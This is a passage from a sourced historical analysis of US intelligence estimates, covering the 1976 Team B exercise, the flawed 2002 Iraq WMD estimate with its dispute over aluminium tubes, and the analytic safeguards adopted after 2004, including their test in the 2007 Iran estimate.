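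The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence later found that the technical exchanges had been the most useful part of the exercise. In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), the committee wrote that there was real give-and-take and that the technical panels "clearly made a constructive contribution". But it was judging how the two sides had worked together, and did not try to decide whose estimates were right.

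Later evidence was less favourable to Team B's conclusions. Garthoff writes that Team B overestimated the accuracy of the Soviet SS-18 and SS-19 missiles. Cahn cites a study by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditors, which concluded from data for 1972 to 1991 that American officials had overestimated the number and effectiveness of Soviet air defences against American bombers.

The complaint about net assessments held up better. *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), a draft internal CIA review, reports that the intelligence agencies' central staff checked several recent estimates and found reasonable support for only about half of these comparisons. The 1975 estimate, for example, stated that most American bombers on alert could survive a submarine missile attack throughout the next ten years, but gave no analysis of whether the bombers would have enough warning to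 take off. In early 1977 the Director's office told the advisory board that future estimates should label such comparisons and explain their basis.

### The objectives panel and the Backfire bomber

Pipes's panel concluded that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war. It also raised the possibility of a shorter-term threat that might peak in about 1980 to 1983. The panel supported its main conclusion with ten papers on particular weapons and programmes, where claims are easier to check than claims about intentions.

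One paper dealt with the Backfire, a new bomber that could easily reach Western Europe and China. Analysts disagreed about whether it was also meant for attacks on the United States. If it was, American negotiators had a reason to count it in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks with Moscow. Most agencies thought it could fly about 2,800 miles out and return without refuelling. A recent CIA analysis put the figure at only 1,850 to 2,100 nautical miles.

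The panel replied with fair points about what the aircraft could do. It said the unrefuelled range mattered little because every Backfire that analysts had seen carried a probe for refuelling in the air, and two refuellings would give even the shortest-range version an intercontinental reach. It added that the United States planned to use its own FB-111 bomber against Soviet targets, although the FB-111 had a shorter range than the lowest estimate for the Backfire.

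The panel acknowledged that the evidence on how the Soviets meant to use the Backfire was mixed. The Soviets had no large fleet of tanker aircraft, Backfire crews had practised little refuelling and flew fairly short missions, and the bombers' bases suggested targets closer to home. The panel countered that the Soviets were also deploying the Fencer, a smaller aircraft better suited to many targets in Europe, so they would hardly need large numbers of Backfires for the same purpose. Only about twenty Backfires were at operational bases, but the panel expected "perhaps 500 aircraft off the line by early 1984" and thought that an expansion of the factory might allow even faster production. Together with the Fencers, that many Backfires would look excessive for regional targets alone.

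The second argument used a forecast as evidence of intent. In 1984 the Soviets had 235 Backfires, less than half the number the panel had predicted, and Garthoff writes that the panel had also considerably overestimated the bomber's range. Without the surplus aircraft, the case for an intercontinental mission rested mainly on the refuelling probes, and the evidence on tankers, training and bases was against it.

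The panel's reasoning about submarines was weaker still. American missile submarines were safe because the Soviets could not find them in the open ocean. Navies usually find submarines by sound, but the Soviets were also researching other methods, such as detecting magnetic disturbances. In 1975 the agencies had estimated that the Soviets had little potential to learn to find the submarines within ten years. The panel reasonably objected that this forecast was too firm, given how poorly American analysts understood the research. It then argued that the Soviets had invested so much that "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand", and suggested that they might already have deployed one.

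During the missile gap, estimators had refused to treat a lack of evidence as proof that the missiles did not exist. The panel went further and treated it as a possible sign that a weapon did exist. But American analysts were at least as likely to see nothing if the Soviets had no such system as if they had hidden one, so seeing nothing could not make a hidden system more likely. The panel would have done better to infer from years of expensive research with no visible result that the research was going badly. No such threat appeared, and the auditors whom Cahn cites found that the technology was still not in sight in the early 1990s.

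Garthoff's comparison of the panel's claims with later evidence covers several other subjects:

| Subject | Team B in 1976 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| SS-16 mobile intercontinental missile | The programme would "continue apace" | The Soviets deployed none |
| SS-20 medium-range missile | The Soviets would keep the option of converting it to intercontinental range | They converted none |
| Mobile missile defence | Mobile parts could give existing air defences a significant ability to stop missiles | The Soviets fielded no such system |
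| Military spending | The civilian economy placed no effective limit on it | Leaders had just slowed the growth of spending, and kept it slow for nine years |

### Mirror-imaging

The panel's main charge against the NIEs was mirror-imaging, or assuming that foreign leaders think as one's own leaders would. The panel said analysts counted weapons using photographs and intercepted signals, then relied on American ideas to explain Soviet motives. Since Americans generally regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, it argued, analysts assumed that the Soviets did too. The panel wanted analysts to pay more attention to Soviet military writings.

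The agencies' own staff largely accepted the charge of mirror-imaging, though in their 1977 review they called the panel's alternative view "asserted, not documented". They found that analysts had expected the Soviets to be satisfied with rough equality, although Soviet writings available at the time suggested they wanted more. They blamed this on a shortage of specialists and on readers' preference for hard facts. They did not accept the panel's suggestion that analysts had played down the Soviet build-up to protect détente. They wrote that the low forecasts of the 1960s had come from technical judgements, such as the view that the missiles the Soviets were deploying were becoming obsolete.

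Garthoff's account suggests that the analysts credited Moscow with a more modest version of deterrence than Washington had adopted, so "mirror-imaging" is not quite the right name for their error. The United States also wanted to deter an attack, and had chosen to build more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles to do so. Analysts who expected the Soviets to do the same would have forecast a force of similar size and been much closer.

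The panel's own approach had a different weakness, which the arms-control specialist Michael Krepon calls "doctrinal literalism" in *Team B* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012). Pipes argued in a 1977 article that the Soviet military generally meant what it said about fighting and winning a nuclear war. Krepon answers that generals write such plans but political leaders must approve them, and leaders of every kind have avoided doing so, even in severe crises. Garthoff finds no evidence that Soviet leaders ever thought they could survive and win a nuclear war, although he accepts that nobody can fully settle the question. He also writes that the agencies' estimates generally overstated the military threat in this period and later, and that the government had needed a more imaginative "Team C" in 1976.

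### The verdicts on Team B

The Senate committee thought outside review of the NIEs was legitimate and believed it would have improved earlier estimates. It also accepted some of the criticisms, especially the technical ones. But it found that the organisers had chosen the objectives panel in a way that "predetermined" the outcome and had supervised it loosely. The panel had spent much of its effort on old NIEs, although the advisory board and Bush had agreed that it would write alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate. The committee recommended that outside reviews continue, with more representative groups and stricter supervision.

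Gary Hart, one of three senators who added their own views, called the exercise "little more than a camouflage" for an effort to make the estimate bleaker. He pointed out that the Defense Department had more people working on the official estimate than the CIA or the State Department, and that every agency could already dissent from it.

Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the selection by arguing that the purpose was to find out why the estimates had been wrong, so it made sense to choose people who had disagreed with them. A similar exercise in 1962 might have used analysts who had doubted the missile gap. This is the best argument for choosing critics, and it works well when the error is established and the task is to explain it. By 1962 satellite photographs had shown that the missile gap did not exist. In 1976 the agencies had certainly underestimated Soviet missile numbers, but no comparable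 evidence showed what Soviet leaders intended. The panel was also making new forecasts, and doubting an earlier estimate does not make someone a good forecaster.

Malcolm Wallop objected to the committee's refusal to say who was right, arguing that nobody could assess the quality of rival estimates without asking which was more accurate. His objection was reasonable, but in 1978 many of the forecasts could not be checked for years. Garthoff could apply Wallop's test because he wrote after the Soviet Union had collapsed and the CIA had released most of the records. He concluded that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the NIE had been wrong, and that Team B's corrections always raised the estimate of the threat. His chapter appeared in a CIA volume, which is a reason for some caution, but the Backfire count and the missing weapons do not depend on his opinion.

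Defenders still credit Team B for its method. In 2025 the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence research institute, republished excerpts from the report with a note crediting it with changing how the CIA evaluated the Soviet threat. The excerpts keep the panel's statement that it had tried to be objective and non-partisan, but replace the sentence before it, in which the panel discloses that the organisers had selected its members for their views, with an ellipsis.

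The claim that Team B changed the CIA's methods is doubtful. Garthoff thinks it had little direct effect on the estimates, and attributes later changes to the estimates of particular weapons to new evidence. But he says Team B encouraged Air Force intelligence and made some of the CIA's language more cautious. In January 1977 the agencies issued an unusual estimate of Soviet objectives that set out two opposing arguments. Bush wrote in *Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence (Bush) to Recipients* that it was meant to help readers understand the dispute "rather than to resolve it".

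### Leaks, rewards and checks

Someone leaked details to the press before the exercise was over, against the instructions of both Bush and the advisory board's chairman. The committee could not establish who. It rejected a December 1976 claim in the New York Times that Team B had turned the official estimate around "180 degrees". The press accounts were garbled and one-sided, and readers could not compare the estimate with Team B's report because both were secret.

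On 2 December, according to the minutes, the panel's members discussed declassifying their report, which an intelligence official had already refused to do. Pipes said he would urge the advisory board to circulate it as widely as possible, and suggested that members could also write articles without secret material. Wolfowitz worried that opponents would use selective leaks to discredit the panel. The discussion shows that the panel had public as well as official readers in mind, but it does not prove that any member leaked anything. Pipes, Nitze and the panel member William Van Cleave also took leading roles in the Committee on the Present Danger, a group formed that year to warn Americans about Soviet power.

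The panel's members came from one side of a public argument and had little to gain from reporting that the agencies were right. A finding of greater danger would support what they had been saying for years and help those who wanted new weapons and opposed détente. Unlike the Air Force during the missile gap, they had no service budget to defend, but their reputations and political cause could bias them in the same direction. The panel suspected the NIEs' authors of the opposite bias, toward conclusions that suited détente. Krepon thinks an individual analyst is usually safer overestimating an enemy's nuclear forces than underestimating them.

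Review by critics also risked overcorrection, because reviewers chosen for opposing the last error are likely to push the next estimate the other way. At the joint meeting in September, one participant described a cycle of underestimates and overestimates. Krepon sees Team B as the turning point between CIA estimates that were too low in the 1970s and too high in the 1980s.

As a useful check on this, the panel proposed that each major estimate carry an annex comparing past estimates with what had happened, written by analysts who had not produced them. The panel was less willing to accept checks on teams like itself. It wanted a new team of outsiders to challenge the NIEs, perhaps every second year, and report directly to the president and the secretaries of state and defence. Other agencies could criticise the team's report only after it was delivered, and nobody could revise it.

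President Carter abolished the advisory board in 1977, and the government did not repeat the experiment.

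## 2002 to 2008: the Iraq weapons estimate and the dispute over pressure

In an October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, US intelligence agencies wrongly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. President George W. Bush was then making the case for war against Iraq. American forces invaded in March 2003 and found no such weapons. Two official inquiries blamed poor analysis and found no analyst who had changed a judgement under political pressure. Critics replied that the inquiries had defined pressure too narrowly and had not examined how officials used the estimate in public.

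### What the agencies claimed, and how fast they wrote it

In the key judgements of *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), the U.S. intelligence agencies stated with high confidence that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons". They had moderate confidence that Iraq did not yet have a nuclear weapon but was likely to have one by 2007 to 2009, and low confidence about when Saddam would use his weapons or whether he would share them with al-Qaeda. They also admitted that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's weapons programmes.

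Bush later appointed a commission under Laurence Silberman, a judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, to find out what had gone wrong. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005) compares the estimate with the findings of the team that searched Iraq after the invasion. The searchers found no evidence that Iraq had tried to revive its nuclear programme after 1991, no biological weapons stockpiles and no substantial chemical ones. Almost the only claim they confirmed was that Iraq had missiles that exceeded the United Nations range limit.

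According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, Senator Richard Durbin requested the estimate on 9 September 2002, and three other senators wrote in the following days. The intelligence agencies had never written an estimate devoted to Iraq's weapons programmes, and they finished this one in three weeks instead of the usual several months. They might have had more time if the CIA's congressional office had passed a related July request from the committee's chairman to the officials responsible.

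Agency representatives settled the text in a single long session. An Energy Department analyst told the Senate committee that this process normally took four to six months, with "a little bit of blood on the floor", and that much of the scientific debate never happened. Most analysts thought more time would have improved the wording without changing the conclusions, and both inquiries agreed. But the rush did affect the nuclear section, because the agencies' expert committee on nuclear intelligence held no meeting on their main technical dispute in the weeks just before the session, despite several attempts to arrange one.

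### The aluminium tubes

That dispute was about metal tubes. In 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 of them. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, the tubes were made of a strong aluminium alloy called 7075-T6 and were 900 millimetres long, with an outer diameter of 81 millimetres and walls 3.3 millimetres thick. UN resolutions barred Iraq from importing tubes of that alloy wider than 75 millimetres, so Iraq was breaking the rules whatever it wanted the tubes for. The ban existed because such tubes could serve as rotors in gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms collect near the wall. This makes it possible to draw off gas richer in the lighter atoms that a bomb requires.

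The CIA soon concluded that the tubes were probably for centrifuges. In December 2000 the agencies had still thought that Iraq had taken no major steps to revive its nuclear programme. According to the WMD Commission, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency would not have changed that view without the tubes.

The Energy Department, which runs the government's nuclear laboratories, thought rockets were the more likely use. In August 2001 its analysts pointed out that the tubes had exactly the dimensions of the Nasser 81, an Iraqi artillery rocket. Iraq had told international inspectors in 1996 that it used the same alloy in those rockets. The tubes were too narrow for centrifuge rotors, and their walls were too thick. After tests at the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the department calculated that Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges made with these tubes to produce enough uranium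 for one bomb a year.

The department accepted that Iraq could use the tubes in centrifuges. The CIA told senior policymakers that all the agencies agreed on this, and also that they disagreed about the tubes' likely use. According to the WMD Commission, the agreement that the tubes could work in centrifuges led many at the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency to treat them as evidence that Iraq was restarting its programme. Many readers of the estimates had made a similar mistake during the missile gap, when they took figures for what the Soviets could build as forecasts of what they would build.

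The CIA also investigated the two explanations unevenly. Iraq had probably copied the Nasser 81 from an Italian rocket, the Medusa, and a CIA officer suggested obtaining the Medusa's specifications. In early September 2002 the agency rejected the idea because it had already judged the tubes were for centrifuges. It relied instead on the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, whose experts on conventional weapons said the tubes were a poor choice for rockets. The centre's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Nasser 81.

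The CIA's handling of its own tests followed the same pattern. A contractor reported spinning a tube at 60,000 revolutions per minute, and the agencies cited this in the estimate as a rough indication that the tubes were suitable for centrifuges. In January 2003 further tests suggested that the tubes were too weak. The CIA challenged the method, and the contractor sent a correction that supported the centrifuge theory but did not convince the Energy Department. The CIA may have had good reason to question the method, but the commission mentions no similar challenge to the first result, which supported the CIA's view.

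Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, but the CIA dismissed this as a cover story. The commission concluded that analysts had made their theory almost impossible to disprove, because they counted both confirming and contradictory facts in its favour. Team B had reasoned in much the same way about Soviet submarine detection.

The Energy Department, where the government's nuclear experts worked, rejected the tubes, the main evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It still agreed with the majority that Iraq was doing so, citing other purchases, the regrouping of nuclear scientists, activity at suspect sites and reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. The agencies later withdrew the report about uranium from Niger, which came from forged documents.

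Only the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the conclusion itself. It saw at most a limited effort and found no compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive one. It accepted the Energy Department's judgement of the tubes and added its own observations, such as that Iraq had done little to keep the purchases secret.

### From the classified text to the speeches

The agencies included both dissents in the classified key judgements, putting the Energy Department's in a single parenthesis and the State Department bureau's in two paragraphs at the end. But they attributed the finding on the tubes to "most agencies". The WMD Commission criticised this phrase because it can hide that a dissenting agency knows more about the subject than the majority. One senior intelligence official remarked that the FBI's vote counted as much as the Energy Department's.

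In May 2002 the White House asked the National Intelligence Council for an unclassified paper on Iraq's weapons. Normally the council writes a classified estimate first and derives the public text from it. This time it began with the public paper, then worked on both in parallel. According to the commission, officials dropped phrases such as "we assess" from the key judgements when they tried to make the two consistent. This made the wording of the classified estimate more certain too. A CIA biological weapons analyst told the Senate committee that it would have been more accurate to write "we assess that Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons".

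The CIA released the public paper, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), on 4 October. Its first sentence states that Iraq "has continued" its weapons programmes, whereas the classified text reads "We judge that Iraq has continued" them. The public paper acknowledged that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but it did not name the Energy Department or the State Department bureau. Senator Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate committee, called the paper a "vivid and terrifying case for war".

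Officials went further in their speeches, citing the tubes as evidence of a centrifuge programme and playing down the dissents, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. A January 2004 study by the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, lists many statements in which the president and senior officials said "we know" when "we suspect" would have been accurate. They also spoke of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as a single threat, although the evidence for a nuclear programme was much weaker.

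In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that he was presenting "facts and conclusions based on solid evidence", though he mentioned that experts disagreed about the tubes. He had tried to remove weak claims from the speech, but nobody warned him about the main source for Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons plants, an informant code-named Curveball. Curveball had invented his story, and some CIA officers had questioned his reliability for months.

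### What the inquiries examined and found

The Senate committee reported first, in July 2004. It had examined the quality of the intelligence and whether anyone had influenced analysts to support policy, but had postponed the question of how officials used the intelligence. The committee found no evidence that officials had attempted to "coerce, influence or pressure" analysts into changing their judgements about Iraq's weapons (conclusions reprinted in OnTheIssues' *The Senate Intelligence Committee unanimous report on Iraq*).

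The Democrats on the committee supported the report but not this finding. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel*, they complained that the report failed to explain the "environment of intense pressure" in which analysts had worked. In PBS's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004), their leader, Jay Rockefeller, called the committee's definition of pressure too narrow. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Statement on Intelligence Report* (2004), its president, Jessica Mathews, said the committee had told "less than half the story".

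Bush's order creating the WMD Commission gave it no authority to investigate how policymakers had used the intelligence, but the commission did question analysts closely about pressure. All of them said that politics had not changed their judgements, and the commission found no evidence to the contrary. It also found no sign of politicization under a wide definition that included unintentional slanting to please policymakers. The commission defended policymakers who ask hard questions, even when they dislike a conclusion or want support for a policy.

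Yet the commission also described a climate that discouraged doubt. The National Intelligence Officer for the Near East and South Asia, the post Pillar then held, told the commission that a "zeitgeist" of concern about Iraq's weapons had surrounded the work, but that he did not see how analysts could have reached a different conclusion from the available intelligence. An Energy Department analyst denied that anyone had pressed his department to agree that Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme. But he also said that it "did not want to come out before the war and say [Iraq] wasn't reconstituting". This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that the department with the most nuclear expertise was reluctant to give an unwelcome answer even without being pressed.

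Analysts at the CIA's weapons centre said their managers had rewarded judgements that fitted the consensus and discouraged those that did not. In a 2004 survey, 17 per cent of the centre's analysts said some managers with strong views made it difficult to publish opposing ones, compared with 23 per cent across the CIA's analytical directorate. By this measure, the centre was no worse than the directorate as a whole.

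After the invasion, two of the centre's analysts pressed managers to reassess its findings on biological and chemical weapons. Both had to leave the centre. According to one of them, managers hesitated to withdraw Curveball's reports because they worried about how this would look to the CIA's leadership and to policymakers. These events came too late to influence the estimate, but they show that the centre had its own reasons to defend a finding after publishing it.

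The Senate committee did not publish its report on officials' public statements until 2008. It found that their statements about a possible nuclear programme generally agreed with the agencies' estimates but did not convey how much the agencies disagreed with each other. Mauroni (2016), in *Chilcot and Opening Old Wounds on WMD Intel*, points out that the Senate had criticised intelligence and policymaking in separate reports. Separate reports were poorly suited to finding indirect politicization.

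### The case that pressure mattered

The Carnegie Endowment's study lists five signs of pressure: Vice President Dick Cheney's repeated visits to the CIA, officials' demands to see raw intelligence, the speed of the estimate, the high number of dissents, and a separate intelligence operation that political appointees set up in the Defense Department. It concludes that the shift in the agencies' judgements during 2002 "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence. The speed and the dissents are weak signs, because senators had asked for the estimate at short notice and intimidated analysts would probably have dissented less.

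Rovner writes in his FPRI essay that until mid-2002 analysts suspected Iraq had kept some weapons but were candid about how little they knew. In his account, policymakers then asked the same questions so often that some analysts thought they wanted a particular answer. Doubts mostly disappeared from papers for senior officials, though they remained in internal documents.

The strongest example in Rovner's essay is the estimate of Iraq's chemical weapons stockpile. No earlier estimate had put it above 100 tons, but in October 2002 the agencies gave an upper limit of 500 tons. According to Rovner, they had no new information and took the number from the size of Iraq's stockpile before the 1991 Gulf War. That points to politicization, but analysts who expected American troops to face these weapons might also have assumed the worst out of caution.

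Two analysts at the National Ground Intelligence Center still preferred a range of 10 to 100 tons and later accused the official in charge of the estimate of suppressing their view. The commission rejected the accusation because the centre had not used several opportunities to record a dissent through the Defense Intelligence Agency.

Rovner is less reliable on the tubes. He describes the CIA's interpretation as apparently a minority position, but when the agencies met to agree on the estimate, four supported it and two opposed it.

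### The case for ordinary error

Jervis's *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* (2006) argues that political bias and hindsight spoiled the inquiries into the Iraq intelligence. He also thinks that both the investigators and the analysts fell short of good scientific practice, because they looked for confirmation, ignored negative evidence and did not test other explanations. On this view, analysts could have made most of their errors without any pressure from the White House.

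The analysts also had good reasons to suspect Iraq. In November 1990 the agencies judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they discovered that it had been much closer than almost anyone had expected. Iraq then deceived UN inspectors for years and stopped their work in 1998. In 2002, analysts worried that they were about to underestimate Iraq again. The commission considered their initial suspicion reasonable but thought that they had come to presume Iraq had the weapons and demanded proof that it did not.

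Other countries' intelligence services, including those of governments that opposed the war, also believed that Iraq had banned weapons. By Jervis's test, if people without the same interest made the same mistake, the interest probably did not cause it. But the services exchanged information, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Jacques Chirac, the French president and one of the few doubters, said that they "intoxicate each other".

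The same test gives a different result for the tubes. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes for the UN, had no stake in an American war. It agreed with the Energy Department in 2001 and again after its inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002. Analysts could therefore examine the evidence and reject the centrifuge theory. But the CIA had adopted that theory in 2001, with the Army centre's support, well before the administration began its public campaign for war. The CIA probably made a mistake at first, and then had little reason to look again because the administration welcomed the finding.

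The analysts' denials are good evidence against direct bullying, because people remember being bullied and the commission interviewed hundreds of current and former intelligence officials. They are much weaker evidence against unconscious accommodation, because an analyst who has gradually adopted the convenient view will sincerely believe it is their own. (Any survey that asks employees about their own judgement has the same limitation, including a 2026 survey of staff at the AI developer Anthropic.) Many analysts told the commission that they could not see how they could have reached any other conclusion, but the State Department's bureau had reached a different one about the nuclear programme. Asking analysts whether they changed a judgement also misses those who never wrote down an unwelcome one.

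Jervis therefore better explains why the agencies believed that Iraq had weapons, but policymakers' wishes help more to explain why the agencies sounded so certain and did not reconsider. Neither American nor British intelligence seriously revisited its assumptions after inspectors returned and found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. Rovner thinks that publishing the assessments made it harder to revise them, because a new assessment would have amounted to a public admission of error.

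### The British comparison

British intelligence was more cautious about the tubes. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes Britain's joint estimates, noted that it had no definitive intelligence connecting them to a nuclear programme. In September 2002 the government nevertheless published a confident dossier on Iraq's weapons, and Prime Minister Tony Blair told Parliament that the intelligence was "extensive, detailed, and authoritative". According to Rovner, a press officer in Blair's office had advised colleagues to publicize that the dossier's "unsupported assertions" came from intelligence.

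Brian Jones, the chief specialist on these weapons in the Defence Intelligence Staff, tried to record his objections and moderate the government's claims. In a review of his memoir, the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organisation, described these attempts as mostly unsuccessful.

Lord Butler's 2004 review criticised the Joint Intelligence Committee for including a report that Iraq could use some weapons within 45 minutes without explaining what the report was thought to refer to. As Jervis notes, the review also recommended that the committee stop issuing public estimates. In 2016 Sir John Chilcot's inquiry, which examined intelligence and policy together, found that officials had presented the threat "with a certainty that was not justified". Mauroni adds that the inquiry criticised senior policymakers for trying to shape the intelligence reports. He also notes that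 nobody asked the committee to review its assessment after September 2002.

### Who made, used and checked the findings

Many agencies produced the estimate, but on the tubes most of them followed the CIA, which had also commissioned the spin tests. The Bush administration wanted support for a policy it already favoured. Congress needed the estimate to decide whether to authorise a war, and voted to authorise it less than two weeks after receiving the estimate. A State Department analyst told the Senate Intelligence Committee that many readers of such estimates look only at the key judgements, so they would have missed the caveats in the main text.

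Overestimating Iraq's weapons programmes was the safer error for the agencies. Missing a real programme would have repeated their embarrassment of 1991, and the public was unlikely to forgive that after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. An overestimate would have matched the views of their most powerful readers, and nobody could be sure it was wrong until inspectors or an invading army had searched the country.

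The Energy Department could check the CIA's technical work, and it correctly concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets. But it could only record its disagreement, and no neutral body was required to settle the dispute before the agencies published. The biological findings were even harder for the agencies to check, because the people who met to agree on the text did not know how heavily those findings depended on one informant. Later rules required the agencies that collect intelligence to review their sources for each estimate. The international inspectors had the best access. In March 2003, shortly before the invasion, their director, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported no evidence that Iraq wanted the tubes for anything except rockets.

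## 2004 to 2026: the safeguards built after Iraq and how they have held

Congress passed the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act* in December 2004, after inquiries had criticised the intelligence agencies over the September 11 attacks and Iraq. The Act created the post of Director of National Intelligence and made the director legally responsible for protecting analysis from bias. The director's office later added common standards for analysts, formal reviews of sources and clearer ways of showing dissent. In 2007 the agencies used these procedures to reverse an important finding about Iran, to the dismay of the White House. Despite the procedures, three senior officials lost their posts after unwelcome assessments in 2025.

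### What the Act requires

Three short sections of the Act deal with analysis. Under section 1017, the Director must make someone responsible for ensuring that agencies carry out alternative analysis, in which analysts deliberately test or argue against a conclusion. Analysts had neglected this on Iraq, seldom considering innocent explanations for what they saw. The section is a milder remedy than Team B, because the Director controls the exercise and no outside board picks the critics. It is also loose, because agencies need to do alternative analysis only "as appropriate", and Congress asked for a single report on how the Director had set up the process.

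Section 1019 requires the Director to appoint a person or office to ensure that finished papers are timely, objective and independent of political considerations, and that analysts have used all available sources and sound methods. This reviewer may oversee analysis in general but may not help produce specific papers, so that nobody reviews their own work. Each year the reviewer selects some topics and examines the papers on them to check whether analysts described the reliability of their sources, stated their uncertainty, separated evidence from assumption and considered alternatives. The reviewer must also survey intelligence staff each year about the objectivity of analysis.

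The reviewer can recommend improvements, but section 1019 gives the reviewer no power to stop or withdraw a paper. The reviews cover finished work, so they will often come too late to affect the decision a paper informed.

Section 1020 requires the Director to name an official, usually called the ombudsman, who can advise analysts, arbitrate disputes and open inquiries into "real or perceived" politicization. Such an official might have helped the two CIA analysts who had to leave the agency's weapons centre after they pressed for a reassessment of the Iraq findings. But Congress wrote the section only for analysts in the Director's own office, so it did not cover those at the CIA or any other agency.

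### Directive 203 and its standards

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) turned these duties into working rules in Intelligence Community Directive 203. It issued the standards in 2007 and reapproved them in 2015 and 2023, according to its web page *IC Analytic Standards*. The directive's 2015 text, *Analytic Standards*, contains five general standards. One forbids analysts to shape an assessment for "advocacy of a particular audience, agenda, or policy viewpoint". Another requires them to follow nine rules of tradecraft, the agencies' word for sound working methods.

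Several of the nine rules correspond to mistakes in the Iraq estimate. Analysts must describe how credible their sources are, including possible motives and the chance of deception. If an argument depends on an assumption, they must state it and explain what would follow if it were wrong. They should also identify what new facts would change their judgement. Listing such facts would have made it harder for the CIA's analysts to treat every fact about the aluminium tubes as support for their theory.

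The directive also sets rules for wording. An analyst who calls an event "likely" must mean that it has a 55 to 80 per cent chance of happening, and "very likely" means 80 to 95 per cent. Analysts must distinguish likelihood from confidence, which concerns the strength of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement. For example, one can be highly confident that a coin has an even chance of landing heads. They may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. They must also explain how a new judgement differs from earlier ones, and they should not avoid difficult judgements merely to reduce the risk of being wrong.

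The directive also opened the ombudsman's office to analysts throughout the intelligence agencies. They must first use their own agency's complaints procedure, unless they believe it would not keep their names confidential. The ombudsman holds no other position and must act independently, but reports to one of the Director's deputies.

The heads of the agencies are mainly responsible for enforcing the standards. They must evaluate their own agencies' papers and report to the Director's office each year. That office also conducts reviews across all the agencies and prepares the findings for Congress. Thomas Fingar, the first deputy director for analysis, set up this system and appointed a historian from Georgetown University to run the standards office. In *From Mandate to Results* (Fingar 2024), his account of the reforms, he explains that he merged the agencies' results in the annual report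 to Congress to prevent invidious comparisons. Each agency privately received its own results with an offer of help. This probably made the agencies more willing to cooperate, but Congress could not see from the merged results which agency was doing badly.

### Source reviews and visible dissents

The Director's office made two further changes to National Intelligence Estimates, described in the public introduction to ODNI's *Iran* (2007). Under the first, the heads of the CIA's spying arm and four other organisations that supply intelligence must submit formal assessments of the strengths, weaknesses and overall credibility of the sources behind an estimate's critical judgements. Such a review before the Iraq estimate would have given the CIA an occasion to warn the other agencies about the informant Curveball. But the review works only if each organisation is frank about its own sources,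 and the CIA was slow to disown Curveball.

The office also committed to reporting why agencies disagreed, not only that they did, and to displaying the differences prominently in the key judgements. In the Iraq estimate, the Energy Department's dissent about the tubes had been easy to miss.

### The Iran estimate of 2007

In 2005 the agencies judged with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons, and the Bush administration was using such assessments to win support for international sanctions. *CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton, 2013), a RAND researcher's case study for the CIA, describes how the agencies changed their minds. By June 2007 they had nearly finished drafting a new estimate that essentially repeated the 2005 judgement. New intelligence then began to suggest that Iran had stopped designing weapons years earlier.

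Members of Congress were waiting for the estimate, but the National Intelligence Council delayed it, and analysts reassessed the old evidence together with the new. They were particularly worried that Iran had planted the new information. They wrote an annex on other ways to interpret that information, and the standards office reviewed the draft separately. Michael Hayden, the CIA's director, spent several afternoons making the two senior officials in charge prove their case.

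The agencies opened the finished estimate by judging with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in autumn 2003. They added that Iran was at least keeping open the option of building a weapon. The Energy Department and the council had only moderate confidence that the halt covered the entire programme, and the key judgements included their reservation. The State Department's intelligence bureau recorded a separate view that Iran was unlikely to be able to make enough uranium for a bomb before 2013.

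President Bush called the opening "eye-popping" and later wrote that he hoped analysts "weren't trying to influence policy". John Bolton, his former ambassador to the United Nations, accused the agencies of either trying to restrain the administration or failing to see how explosive their first sentence was. Bush also noted that the Europeans, Russians and Chinese became less enthusiastic about new sanctions. But according to Treverton, later information tended to confirm the finding, and senior intelligence officials repeated it until at least early 2012, under a different president.

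This is the best evidence that the safeguards can work, though new intelligence deserves much of the credit. In the first half of 2007 the reformed council followed its new procedures and was still about to repeat a judgement that it soon abandoned. The procedures are more likely to have helped when new evidence then cast doubt on that judgement. The agencies reopened it even though it was already on the public record, which they had not done in early 2003. Bush thought analysts might have been so anxious not to exaggerate again after Iraq that they underestimated Iran. The finding has held up, which counts against this, but the agencies' recent embarrassment may still have made the finding easier for them to accept.

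One of the new rules also contributed to a misunderstanding. Directive 203 required the agency heads to draw attention to changes, and they put the halt first because they thought it the most important one. In a footnote, they defined "nuclear weapons program" to exclude Iran's declared civil work on uranium, which was the main target of the sanctions and would determine how soon Iran could build a bomb. The agencies had decided to keep the text secret, so they wrote it for specialists, who could be expected to know this. Bush declassified the key judgements within days, partly because he expected them to leak.

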